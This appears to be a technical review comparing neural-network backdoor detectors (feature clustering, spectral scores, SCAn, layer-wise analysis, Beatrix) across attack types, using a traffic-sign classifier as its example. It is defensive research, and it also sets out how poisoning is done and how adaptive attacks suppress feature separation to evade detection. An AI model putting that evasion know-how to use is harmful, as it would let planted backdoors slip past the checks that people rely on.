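# Backdoor detectors for neural networks: hidden-layer features, input perturbation and segmentation compared on cost, live monitoring and range of attacks

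## Backdoors, detectors and the claim that each detector has its setting

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker places in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. On ordinary inputs the model works as its users expect. When the trigger is present, the model gives an answer the attacker chose beforehand, called the target class. A backdoor detector is a program that looks for evidence of such behaviour in the training data, the model itself or its inputs. Backdoors in neural networks became an active research subject in 2017, and most of the work since then concerns image classifiers.

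The running example is a network that reads traffic signs for a car. *BadNets* (2017), one of the field's first papers, built a backdoored network of this kind for each of three triggers: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. Each trigger was about the size of a Post-it note and was placed at the bottom of the sign. Each network read more than 90% of the stop signs marked with its trigger as speed-limit signs. The researchers then stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The yellow-square network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

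The backdoor usually gets in through training, which adjusts a classifier's weights, a large set of numbers, to reduce the total error over all the training examples. Suppose an attacker has added pictures of stop signs with a yellow square stuck on them and labelled them "speed limit". *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) splits the total error into two parts, one for the clean examples and one for the altered ones. Ordinary training reduces both. It doesn't distinguish useful patterns from planted ones, so the network learns that a yellow square means "speed limit" in the same way that it learns everything else.

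Testing the finished network on ordinary photographs does not reveal a backdoor, because the backdoor stays dormant until its trigger appears. In an early digit-recognition experiment that Guo and colleagues describe, the attacker altered a tenth of the training images. The trigger then worked more than 99% of the time, while accuracy on untouched digits fell by only 0.17%, too little for a buyer to notice.

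### Kinds of attack

Many detectors rely on some assumption about what the trigger looks like or how it behaves, and attacks differ in which assumptions they satisfy.

The Post-it note is a visible patch. To add such a patch digitally, the attacker takes an image $x$, a pattern $v$ and a mask $m$ that marks where the pattern goes. The attacker replaces each pixel $x_{ij}$ inside the mask with $v_{ij}$ and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. The trigger is small and has the same position and appearance in every image.

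A blended pattern mixes with the image instead of covering it. Inside the mask the new pixel is

$$\tilde{x}_{ij} = \lambda v_{ij} + (1-\lambda)x_{ij},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the pattern shows. At $\lambda = 1$ this is the patch again. At $\lambda = 0.2$ the pattern is a faint overlay, and the mask may cover the whole picture, so that no single region contains the trigger. Guo and colleagues describe an attack of this type on face recognition, with a pair of black-framed glasses as the pattern. It succeeded more than 90% of the time although the attacker had altered only about one training image in ten thousand.

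A warping attack uses a slight distortion of the image as its trigger, instead of an added pattern. The attacker moves pixels along a smooth field of displacements, a change that people are poor at noticing. Guo and colleagues summarise experiments on four image collections, including one of German traffic signs, in which warping attacks worked close to 100% of the time and did not reduce accuracy on normal images. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) shows the same traffic sign with five different triggers that have little in common beyond their effect on a backdoored model: a patch, a blended pattern, a warp, an image filter and a trigger produced by a learning procedure.

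In the stop-sign attack, anyone who looked through the training set could find stop signs labelled "speed limit". A clean-label attack leaves no such mistake because the attacker alters only pictures that already belong to the target class. Speed-limit signs carry the hidden pattern and keep their correct label. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that such attacks typically need more elaborate optimisation, and often substitute data or inside knowledge of the model.

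Sample-specific triggers differ from one input to the next because a separate program, often a neural network, computes a new one for each picture. In some of these attacks, a trigger made for one stop sign has no effect on another. Sample-specific triggers violate an assumption behind many older detectors, which Abbasi and colleagues describe as the belief that every backdoor must rely on one universal trigger or a few repeated ones.

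In a source-specific attack, the trigger works only on some classes. For example, a sticker might make the model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign but have no effect on a yield sign. A defender who tries the sticker on a random assortment of signs may therefore see little effect. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, observed that most attacks and defences at that time concerned triggers that work on every class. This imbalance affects how much we can learn from older test results.

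These labels overlap. "Patch", "blended" and "warped" describe how the trigger looks, "clean-label" describes what happened to the training labels, and the other two describe where the trigger works. A single attack can be blended, clean-label and source-specific at once. A detector that catches "blended attacks" in one experiment may have been tested only on the version with wrong labels and one fixed pattern.

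### How researchers measure attacks and detectors

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples the attacker has altered, $|I_p|/N$, where $I_p$ is the set of altered examples and $N$ is the total number of examples. Guo and colleagues also define the rate within a single class, which can be much higher. If an attacker alters 1% of the images in a dataset of ten equally large classes and gives them all the same wrong label, they make up about 9% of the target class. This higher rate is the relevant one for a detector that examines the training data class by class.

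Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs for which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Guo and colleagues leave out test images that already belong to the target class when they calculate this rate, while Popovic and colleagues keep them in. With ten equally common classes and an accurate classifier, a trigger that does nothing scores about zero by Guo's method and about 10% by Popovic's. This difference hardly matters for an attack that works 99% of the time, but it matters when a defence has lowered the rate and the reader wants to know whether any of the backdoor is left.

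A detector is a classifier with two answers, so it can miss a triggered or poisoned item or flag a clean one. Its true positive rate is the share of triggered or poisoned items it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean items it flags. Because triggers are rare, most alarms can be false even when the false positive rate is low. Suppose a car's camera passes ten thousand signs to the classifier and one of them carries the sticker. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% raises about a hundred false alarms and at most one correct one.

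The effect of a false positive depends on what the detector judges. At a false positive rate of 5%, a detector that filters a clean training set of 50,000 images discards 2,500 good ones. One that screens finished models rejects one sound model in twenty, and one that monitors a camera feed raises an alarm at one ordinary sign in twenty. *SecurityNet* (2023), a study of publicly available models, ran three detectors on networks that were presumably free of backdoors and recorded how often each detector classified a network as backdoored. This gives a false positive rate per model, which can't be converted into a false positive rate per image.

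### Three things a detector can judge

The calculations above treat a training set, a finished model and a single live input separately. Guo and colleagues base their whole classification of defences on this division because each object requires a defender in a different position.

To judge a training set, the defender must train the network or at least be able to inspect the data before training ends. Most methods of this type also need a network trained on the suspect data, because they feed each example through it and read the hidden-layer features, the numbers the network computes between its input and its output. The defender then removes the examples flagged as suspicious and trains again. A company that buys a finished sign reader cannot do any of this. These methods also cannot detect attacks that leave the data untouched, such as editing the weights directly or building the backdoor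 into the structure of the network. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) calls the second kind an architectural backdoor and cites an experiment in which researchers reset all the weights of such a network and retrained it on clean images. The backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time, against less than 2% for an ordinary backdoor of the *BadNets* type.

To judge a finished model, the defender needs the model and usually a small set of clean inputs to run through it. Some methods need more. Popovic and colleagues consider a developer who has obtained a sign classifier from an untrusted supplier and must decide whether to use it before it goes into a car. The developer has no training data and only one copy of the model, which may be a sealed program that accepts images and returns answers but hides its weights. When Popovic and colleagues compared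 existing detectors against these conditions, most failed at least one. Some methods read the weights, and others need a stock of other models to compare with. For one detector that Gao and colleagues describe, the designers trained 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored models so that it could learn the difference.

A detector of live inputs has the narrower task of deciding whether the current picture carries a trigger. The defender may need only the ability to query the model and some clean pictures for setting the alarm threshold. Waiting for live inputs also helps the defender, because an attacker who controls the training can keep the trigger secret until the day of the attack but must then show it to the camera. However, the check has to be fast because it stands between the camera and the decision. Guo and colleagues list efficiency as a requirement for detectors at this level, with self-driving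 cars as their example. Popovic and colleagues rule the approach out for their own developer because safety rules may forbid waiting until an attack on some user reveals the problem.

The same detector can be used to check either single inputs or whole models. STRIP was designed to check single inputs, but *SecurityNet* used it to judge whether whole models were backdoored. Readers therefore can't tell from a detector's name alone what a published figure for it measures.

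### The claim in three premises

These differences suggest a division of labour among detectors. The claim has three premises.

1. Feature detectors, which look for anomalies in hidden-layer features, belong in training. The party that trains the network holds both the data and the network, and poisoning leaves a trace inside. In *BadNets* the traffic-sign networks had dedicated neurons in their last convolutional layer (the last of the layers that scan the image for patterns) that responded to the presence of the trigger.
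2. Perturbation detectors, which alter an input repeatedly and watch how the model's answer changes, are cheap enough for live use. They need no retraining and no view of the weights. The cost is a number of extra queries for each picture.
3. Segmentation or reconstruction copes with the widest range of attacks. A segmentation detector cuts out the image region that drives the model's answer and tests or replaces it. It can do so without having seen the trigger before, and the same holds for methods that reconstruct a trigger from the model.

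Recent surveys also match detectors to settings, but more cautiously. Abbasi and colleagues call filters based on hidden-layer features effective against many training-set attacks, especially those with wrong labels and patch triggers. They find perturbation-based checks attractive for deployed systems, but note that these checks take time and produce false alarms. They support a narrower version of the third premise, recommending detectors that locate and cut out a region when the attack uses a compact, reusable patch. They expect more general coverage from methods that examine hidden-layer features or apply controlled transformations to the image. They conclude that no single class of defence "yet offers universal protection".

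Childress and colleagues, who survey backdoors built into a network's structure, reach some of the same matches between detectors and settings. They match the two best-known feature detectors to poisoned training data, where unusual activations reveal the attack. For systems in use they recommend checks of the STRIP type. A table lists the strengths of these checks as "Low overhead; continuous monitoring", which is very nearly the second premise, but it gives no running times. They also note that such checks miss backdoors whose outputs stay plausible. They describe trigger reconstruction as effective at first, for simple triggers in image classifiers, but much less reliable for triggers made of several parts, though they single out *DeBackdoor* for near-perfect detection across several kinds of attack.

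The second match predates both surveys. In a 2020 review, Gao and colleagues described STRIP as simple, efficient and unaffected by the size of the trigger. Gao led the design of STRIP, and Doan led the design of Februus, a detector that cuts out and repaints part of the image, so their review partly describes their own work.

The wish behind the third premise is easy to find in current research. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) proposes a way to detect triggered images and clean them with only query access to the model. It points to triggers that change in appearance or position from sample to sample, and concludes that defences should not rely on fixed assumptions about a trigger's appearance, size or position. This is a goal for detectors, and tests are needed to show whether segmentation or reconstruction meets it.

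### Three questions inside one claim

The claim covers what a detector inspects, when it inspects it, and what it assumes about the trigger. These are separate questions, so the claim is not a single ranking of detectors by setting. The first premise concerns both what is inspected and when, since it pairs hidden-layer features with the training stage. The second concerns timing and is based on cost. The third concerns assumptions about the trigger and does not involve timing or cost.

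| Detector | What it inspects | When it runs, on the usual match | What it typically assumes about the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature detector | Hidden-layer features of training examples | Before the final training run | Poisoned examples look different from clean ones inside the network |
| Perturbation detector | Answers to altered copies of one input | While the system is in use | The trigger's hold on the answer reacts to alteration differently from ordinary image content |
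| Segmentation detector | One region of one input | While the system is in use | The trigger sits in a compact region |
| Trigger inversion | Answers of a finished model to candidate triggers | Before deployment | A trigger within the range of the search works on many inputs |

The rows describe how these detectors are usually designed, but other combinations exist. A defender can read hidden-layer features from a live camera image as well as from a training example. Perturbation can also be used on training data. Gao and colleagues mention a later method that used the idea behind STRIP to find triggers in poisoned training text. So evidence that feature detectors work well on training data does not show that they can only be used there, and a defender can't infer a perturbation detector's speed from its accuracy.

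Papers also differ in how they classify when a defence is applied. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) separates techniques applied before deployment from those applied after it. *TimeGuard* (2026), a defence for networks that forecast time series, separates a training phase from an inference phase, but its training phase includes work done before, during and after training. *Beyond Small Patches* treats those as three distinct stages and adds use after deployment as a fourth. An inspection of a finished sign reader therefore counts as a training-phase defence in *TimeGuard* and as a post-training defence in *Beyond Small Patches*. The first premise concerns a narrower period than either label covers, when the defender still has the training examples and can decide which ones to keep.

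### Two meanings of "reconstruction"

The word "reconstruction" in the third premise is also ambiguous, since in this literature it can mean restoring an image or recovering a trigger. Of the premise's ambiguities, this is the most likely to mislead.

Image restoration, the approach Februus takes, starts from a single picture. The program finds the region that seems to drive the model's answer, removes it and fills the gap with plausible content. Applied to the stickered stop sign, it should produce a stop sign with no sticker, which the classifier then labels correctly. The defender gets a usable image but may never learn whether the model has a backdoor, since the program can treat every incoming picture the same way. Gao and colleagues note that the method is sensitive to large triggers, because a trigger that covers much of the picture leaves little to restore it from.

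Trigger inversion recovers a trigger from the model, without needing any triggered pictures. The program searches for a change that pushes many clean inputs into the same class. If a small yellow square turns nearly every clean sign into "speed limit", and no comparably small change turns nearly every sign into any other class, the model is suspect. The defender gets a verdict on the model and an estimate of the trigger. *Deep Learning Backdoors* treats these as separate tasks, along with removing the backdoor. Not every method performs all of them.

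The two procedures can fail on different attacks. A restoration method that looks for one compact region has nothing obvious to remove when the trigger is a warp. A search for triggers can find warps if its designers include them, as Popovic and colleagues do by using general templates, including patches, blends, filters and warps. Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-Engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), point out that earlier methods assumed a static pattern in the image itself and so failed on triggers such as a change of artistic style. They therefore moved the constraint on the search from the pixels to the hidden-layer features.

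The two methods also run at different times. A program that repaints a stop sign has to finish before the car acts on the sign, whereas a search through a model's possible triggers can run overnight before anyone installs the model. Testing DeBackdoor on five kinds of trigger therefore doesn't show what range of attacks an image-repainting program works against, even though both methods can be described as "segmentation or reconstruction".

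## Using hidden-layer features to find poisoned training data

A backdoored sign reader gives the label "speed limit" both to real speed-limit signs and to stop signs with a yellow square, the trigger. When it sees a real speed-limit sign, it responds to the features of speed-limit signs. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) argued in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* that when it sees an altered stop sign, it responds to the features of a stop sign together with the trigger. This difference may show up in the hidden-layer features, so a defender who plots them for every picture labelled "speed limit" may see two clusters of points where a clean class would give one.

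Experiments support this account well. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) pasted a trigger onto random pictures that belonged to no class of traffic sign, and the backdoored networks put at least 98.7% of them in the target class. In one of these experiments, the poisoned images all came from a single kind of sign and made up only 0.5% of the training set, yet the trigger moved more than half of the signs across all kinds into the target class. The networks had evidently learned the trigger largely separately from the sign beneath it.

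Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) explain in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* why training would have this effect. The trigger alone predicts the label, so training strengthens its signal in the features until the altered examples stand out. Their method failed on raw pixels, where the signal is too weak to use. Chen and colleagues also found that features worked better for handwritten digits. Grouping the raw images sorted 58.6% of them correctly into poisoned and clean, compared with 99.97% when they grouped the features.

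### Activation Clustering

Activation Clustering is the detector that Chen and colleagues built on this idea. It begins with five steps:

1. Train a network on the whole suspect dataset.
2. Run every training example through the network and record the values in its last hidden layer.
3. Sort these records by class.
4. Compress each record to about ten numbers, because distances between points become uninformative when each point has thousands of coordinates.
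5. Split each class into two groups with k-means, a procedure that assigns each point to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until the groups stop changing.

K-means returns two groups whether or not the class contains any poison, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues tried three tests. The one that needs the least computation compares the sizes of the groups. When 15% of a class was poisoned, it usually split about 15 to 85, while clean classes split more evenly, at worst 30 to 70. Another test uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two groups fit the data. No clean class scored above 0.11 and most poisoned classes did, but two poisoned classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09, so no threshold separated every poisoned class from every clean one.

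The most reliable test trains a second network without the suspect group and then uses it to classify that group. If the group consists of stop signs with stickers, the new network has not learned to link the sticker to the attacker's label, so it should classify most of them as stop signs. Let $l$ be the number of examples that it assigns to their given label and $p$ the number that it assigns to the most common other class. A ratio $l/p$ below 1 suggests poison. In the experiments, the ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned groups and at least 3.5 for clean ones. The test requires an additional training run.

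Activation Clustering correctly sorted every image in a version of the running example with Post-it-like squares on stop signs, and it did equally well on film reviews with a planted signature at the end. But in these tests the attackers had altered a large share of a class, between 10% and 33%. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2024), in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-Based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, point out that k-means works poorly on groups of very unequal size, and attackers who can change labels often need to alter only a small share of the class. The retraining test also assumes that poisoned examples have wrong labels. The second network would probably still classify a real speed-limit sign with a hidden pattern as a speed-limit sign, so a clean-label attack should pass the test.

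### Spectral Signatures

Spectral Signatures, the method of Tran and colleagues, also starts by training a network on the suspect data and collecting features class by class. Instead of splitting the class in two, it gives every example a score for how unusual it is. Write $h_i$ for the features of example $i$ and $\bar h$ for the average over its class. The defender subtracts $\bar h$ from every $h_i$ and finds the direction $v$ along which the centred features vary most, known as the top singular vector. The score is

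$$s_i = \big((h_i - \bar h)\cdot v\big)^2 .$$

The defender removes the highest-scoring examples and trains a new network from scratch on the rest. The number removed depends on a guess about how many examples are poisoned. Tran and colleagues take an upper bound on that number and remove one and a half times as many from each class.

Suppose a class has ten examples that differ only along $v$, with eight clean ones at 0 and two poisoned ones at 5. The average is 1, so each clean example scores $(0-1)^2 = 1$ and each poisoned one scores $(5-1)^2 = 16$. With an upper bound of two poisoned examples, the defender removes three examples, both poisoned ones and one clean one. If there are five of each, the average is 2.5 and every example scores 6.25, so the scores can't distinguish poisoned examples from clean ones. If seven of the ten are poisoned, the average is 3.5, and the defender removes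 clean examples first because they score 12.25 and the poisoned ones score 2.25.

So the method needs the poisoned examples to be a minority of their class. They also have to lie far enough from the clean ones. Tran and colleagues prove that the two groups can be told apart along $v$ if

$$\|\mu_{\text{clean}} - \mu_{\text{poisoned}}\|^2 \ \ge\ \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

where the two $\mu$ are the group averages, $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class (below one half), and $\sigma^2$ is a ceiling on the variance within either group in any direction. At a share of 5% the averages have to be about 11σ apart, and at 1% about 24σ. This condition is sufficient and not necessary, and Tran and colleagues didn't try to make the constant tight. Still, it shows the direction of the difficulty: the less poison there is, the further away it has to lie.

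Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They used small marks as triggers and 250 or 500 poisoned images. One round of removal left no poisoned images in nine of the sixteen runs in their main results. The worst run left 57 of 250, but the attack success rate after retraining still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%.

The method doesn't check whether a class is poisoned, so it discards images from every class. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) found that it discarded between 4.2% and 4.5% of the clean images in CIFAR-10 when the training set contained 150 poisoned images. This matches the method's rule, which removes 225 images from each of the ten classes, or 2,250 in total, of which at most 150 can be poisoned.

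### Later repairs

Much of the later work keeps the trained network and the features and changes either the way of grouping or the test for poison.

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019), in *A Benchmark Study of Backdoor Poisoning for DNN Classifiers*, describe a method called cluster impurity, which lets the data determine the number of groups in a class instead of fixing it at two. It then blurs the images in each group slightly and checks whether the network classifies them differently. Blurring rarely changes the classification of a clean speed-limit sign, but it can erase a tiny trigger, so that the network classifies the altered stop signs as stop signs again. In one experiment, the class features formed 18 groups across all ten classes, and blurring strongly affected the classifications in only the poisoned group.

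Xiang and colleagues compared three detectors on CIFAR-10 with a trigger that slightly changed one pixel. Cluster impurity found 96% to 99% of the poisoned images and flagged less than half a percent of the clean ones. Activation Clustering found 62% to 85%, even though the researchers specified which class was poisoned and which of the two groups to remove. Spectral Signatures found 44% to 67% while flagging half of all clean images. This seems to conflict with the near-perfect removal that Tran and colleagues reported, since some of their triggers were also single pixels. The strength of the trigger may explain the difference, because Xiang and colleagues deliberately used faint changes, and Activation Clustering generally did better as the change grew. Guo and colleagues also noted in their 2021 survey that a one-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 leaves the features poorly separated.

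The comparison favors cluster impurity, though, because blurring easily removes a one-pixel change. A smooth pattern across the whole image would survive blurring. In a clean-label attack, the model's prediction should also stay the same after blurring.

SCAn, the detector of Tang and colleagues, brings in information from the other classes. It treats the features of an image as the sum of two parts,

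$$h = \mu_t + e,$$

where $\mu_t$ is the identity of class $t$ and $e$ is variation such as lighting or camera angle. The assumption is that this variation follows the same distribution in every class: dusk changes a photograph of a stop sign in much the same way as one of a speed-limit sign. The defender estimates the variation from a small set of clean images. For each class, a statistical test then asks whether one identity plus this variation explains the features, or whether two identities explain them much better. Two identities in one class suggest poison.

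SCAn improves most on Activation Clustering against source-specific triggers, which Tang and colleagues found to leave triggered and clean features mixed together. They set each detector to catch 95% of poisoned classes on German traffic signs and counted how many clean classes it flagged. Activation Clustering flagged none with ordinary triggers but 77.5% with source-specific ones, too many to be useful. SCAn flagged only 0.15% with source-specific triggers. However, SCAn compares classes with one another, so poisoning many of them weakens it. It began to miss poisoned classes once there were eight or more triggers with different targets, unless the defender had more clean data.

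SCAn has had mixed results in other studies. Guo and colleagues state that it fails against sample-specific triggers, probably because the variation inside the poisoned class then differs from that in other classes. But in tests by Qi and colleagues, it removed 92% of the poison from one attack of this type and 63% from another. In the same tests, it removed none of the poison from a blended attack with 150 altered images, though Tang and colleagues had reported success against a blended trigger.

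The 2024 method of Guo and colleagues replaces k-means with density-based clustering. The program looks for regions where points lie close together and treats each dense region as a group, however many there are and however unequal their sizes. A varied clean class may break up into several groups, so the defender needs a way to find the poisoned one. For each group, the defender takes the average of its features and subtracts the average of some known clean images from the same class:

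$$\beta = \bar h_{\text{group}} - \bar h_{\text{clean}} .$$

The defender then adds $\beta$ to the features of clean images from all the other classes. For a group of ordinary speed-limit signs, $\beta$ is small and adding it changes little. For the stop signs with stickers, $\beta$ contains whatever the network uses to recognise the sticker, so adding it to the features of a yield sign should change the network's answer to "speed limit". If most images switch to the class being tested, the group is poisoned.

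This test doesn't need wrong labels or a trigger that a blur can erase. Guo and colleagues tried it against clean-label, source-specific and sample-specific attacks, and with up to 55% of the target class poisoned. They reported better results than Activation Clustering, cluster impurity and SCAn throughout. The method still relies on poisoned examples forming their own groups, so their description of it as universal is too strong. If the poisoned examples are scattered among the clean ones, the group averages will mostly reflect clean images.

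### When the features do not separate

All of these detectors assume that poisoned and clean examples of the same class occupy different parts of feature space, which Qi and colleagues call the latent separability assumption. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that some assumption is unavoidable, because without one there is no way to define a backdoored example. The usefulness of these detectors depends on how often their assumption holds and how much a defender loses when it doesn't.

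The separation held for all six established attacks that Qi and colleagues tested, including clean-label, source-specific and sample-specific ones. SPECTRE, a later detector based on robust statistics, removed between 96% and 100% of the poison in each case and lost about 0.2% of the clean images. On the same data, Activation Clustering removed all the poison from the visible-patch attack and none from the blended one. The blended attack's poison was also separable, but the method's two-way split missed it, quite possibly because the 150 poisoned images made up only about 3% of their class.

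Qi and colleagues then built two attacks meant to suppress the separation between poisoned and clean features. SPECTRE's removal rate fell to 6.9% against one and to zero against the other, and after cleaning and retraining, the attacks still succeeded 69% and 95% of the time. Activation Clustering and SCAn removed nothing from either, and Spectral Signatures removed 13% and 10%. The assumption that the features separate had failed, so a better clustering procedure of the same type might not have helped. Some difference between the features did remain when the researchers drew the best possible boundary using their knowledge of which images were poisoned. The attacks also became easier to detect when the number of poisoned images rose to about 1,000.

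*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) had reported a similar result after running Spectral Signatures on classes of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, in which the features of poisoned and clean images barely separated. The researchers specified which class to examine and let the detector flag 135 images. For most pairs of classes it found no poisoned images, and in its best case it found almost half of the 100.

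### The same detector on program code

Spectral Signatures can perform very differently on different triggers, even when the attack isn't designed around the detector. In *Hybrid backdoor attacks for deep code models*, Geng (2025) tested it on a model that writes short descriptions of computer programs. Both tests used the same model and the same Java training functions, with 1% of them poisoned. The detector found 92.4% of the poisoned functions when the trigger was dead code, meaning a line that never runs, but only 18.6% when the trigger was a change to the function's signature, the part that declares its inputs. After cleaning, the attack success rate was 12.3% with dead code and 62.4% with the signature change. Geng's explanation is that signatures are a natural part of any function, so changing one leaves little trace in the features.

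Part of such a gap may come from the detector's settings. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested 28 settings on nine combinations of trigger and poisoning rate. They varied several parameters, including the number of directions used for the score, which is one in the original method and usually ten in work on code. The usual setting was not the best in six of the nine cases. In one of those six, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time with the usual setting, compared with 4.3% with the best one. In another, it succeeded 99% of the time even with the best setting.

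At a poisoning rate of 1%, the average attack success rate after cleaning was 11% with ten or more directions and 98% with three or fewer. Le and colleagues recommend fewer directions at higher poisoning rates, but the advantage was small compared with the spread of the results. More importantly, they chose the best settings by measuring how well each attack worked after cleaning. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do that, and rarely knows the poisoning rate either.

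They also found that recall (the true positive rate) is a weak guide to safety. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 examples are poisoned and a detector removes 900 of them. Recall is 90%, but about 1% of the remaining data is poisoned, and in their experiments 1% was enough for an attack to succeed every time. The share of clean examples among those the defender keeps was a better guide. Calculating it requires knowing which examples are poisoned, so it helps researchers compare detectors more than it helps a defender choose one.

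### What the defender needs, and when

Most of the five methods described in detail need more than the labelled training data, a trained network and access to its hidden layers. All five also make an assumption beyond separation between poisoned and clean examples.

| Detector | What else the defender supplies | Further assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | Nothing | Poisoned examples have wrong labels or form the smaller group |
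| Spectral Signatures | An upper bound on the number of poisoned examples | Poisoned examples are a minority, far from the class average |
| Cluster impurity | A blurring filter | Blurring removes the trigger and changes the answer |
| SCAn | A small set of clean images | Clean classes all vary in the same way |
| Density-based clustering | Some clean images of every class | The average of a poisoned group carries the trigger's effect |

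After detecting the poisoned digits, Chen and colleagues corrected their labels and trained the existing network on those digits alone. This took 14 passes through the corrected examples, whereas retraining from scratch took 80 passes through the full dataset.

These detectors work between the first training run and the final one, so it is slightly misleading to call this detection "during" training. All five methods begin with a finished training run on the suspect data, and Guo and colleagues say explicitly that theirs comes immediately after the model has been trained. The network has to learn the backdoor before its features can reveal the poisoned data. There is a hint of this in the results of Tran and colleagues, where the run that left 57 poisoned images behind was also the one in which the first network had learned the trigger least well.

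Even that describes the usual practice more than a technical limit. Tang and colleagues assume a defender who has the data and the model but takes no part in training. An outside auditor with the same access could run the analysis months after the model was deployed, though the warning might come too late.

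## Using hidden-layer features to check live inputs

Feature detectors can also check pictures from the car's camera once the network is in use, so the first premise describes a common use of these detectors, not a limit on them. But a live detector receives one input at a time, so it can't search a whole class of examples for a second cluster.

SCAn, which tests whether a class has one identity or two, can run on live inputs, but it has to accumulate evidence first. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, cite its designers' estimate that it needs about 50 triggered images before it can reliably detect more. An intruder could therefore get past a face-recognition lock dozens of times before the first alarm.

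### Measuring distance from clean data

Other live detectors avoid this wait by starting from a small set of inputs that the defender trusts to be clean. The usual scheme has four steps:

1. Run the trusted inputs through the network and record their features.
2. Summarise the normal features of each class, for example by their average and spread.
3. For each new input, see which class the network predicts and measure how far the input's features lie from that class's summary.
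4. Raise an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold.

The defender can set the threshold without seeing a trigger. If 95% of trusted inputs score below it, the false positive rate should be about 5%, provided live inputs resemble the trusted ones.

Ordinary distance is a crude choice for the third step, because some features vary more than others and many vary together. Mahalanobis distance allows for both:

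$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)} .$$

Here $h$ is the vector of the new input's features, and $\mu$ is the average feature vector for clean inputs. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ gives how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair varies together.

Suppose there are two features, each with average 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. For an input with features $(a, b)$ the formula becomes

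$$d^2 = \frac{a^2 - 1.6\,ab + b^2}{0.36} .$$

The points $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are both about 1.41 from the average in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.05 and 3.16. The second point is much more suspicious because clean inputs rarely have one feature high and the other low.

### Which layer to read

Most feature detectors use features from the last layer before classification. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, tested whether this is the best layer to use. At each layer, they compared the features of clean and triggered images with the average features of clean images from the target class. They used cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their magnitudes.

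In the second half of the network, the clean images moved towards their class average first, and the triggered images followed some layers later, once the network had responded to the trigger. The gap between the two groups therefore peaked somewhere in the later layers and could almost disappear by the last one.

A defender has no triggered images for finding the peak, so the method uses clean ones. It finds the layer where clean images' similarity to their class average rises most sharply, then measures similarity at that layer and the two before it. A new input's score is the sum of its similarities at these three layers. The detector flags the input if its score is more than 2.5 standard deviations below the average for clean images.

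Detection depended heavily on the choice of layer in one test with a patch trigger on German traffic signs. The method caught 1.3% of triggered images when it used the usual layer and 99.99% when it used the three selected ones. Switching to the selected layers also raised Activation Clustering from 0.3% to 96% and SCAn from 46% to 86%. Training-stage detectors also usually use a single late layer, which may explain some of their failures.

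Jebreel and colleagues tested six attacks, including clean-label, warping and sample-specific ones, and reported an average true positive rate of 98.1% on CIFAR-10 and 100% on traffic signs. The false positive rates were 1.3% on CIFAR-10 and 5.9% on traffic signs. These are the designers' own figures, from one network on each dataset, and the rule for choosing layers isn't exact. For the warping attack on CIFAR-10, the three selected layers together detected 91% of triggered images, while the best single layer detected 98% and the last layer detected none.

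In another test, an adaptive attacker targeted the assumption that triggered features point in a different direction from clean ones. Detection on CIFAR-10 stayed at 94% until the attack was strong enough to damage the network. Detection then fell to 24%, but accuracy on clean images also dropped from 90% to 80%, which a buyer could notice.

### Beatrix and correlations between features

Ma and colleagues designed Beatrix mainly for sample-specific triggers, which can leave the average features of triggered and clean images hard to tell apart. It looks instead at which features occur together. A convolutional layer produces many feature maps, grids that each show where in the image one kind of pattern appears. If $v_{ik}$ is the value of map $i$ at position $k$, the Gram matrix has the entries

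$$G_{ij} = \sum_k v_{ik}v_{jk} .$$

If two maps each have only two positions, they can both be $(1, 0)$ for a clean image, so the two patterns appear in the same place and $G_{12} = 1$. For a triggered image, the maps can be $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which gives $G_{12} = 0$. Each map has the same total and strength in both images, so only the entry that combines them changes. Beatrix also calculates versions of the matrix from higher powers of the features, usually up to the fourth, which give more weight to strong responses.

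The defender calculates a normal range for each entry from about 30 clean images per class. The range extends ten times the median absolute deviation (the typical distance from the median) on either side of the median. A new image's score is the average amount by which its entries fall outside their ranges. A few odd reference images hardly change the median, and Beatrix still worked when up to 5 of the 30 images per class were poisoned. This tolerance is useful because a person checking the reference images by eye could miss an invisible trigger.

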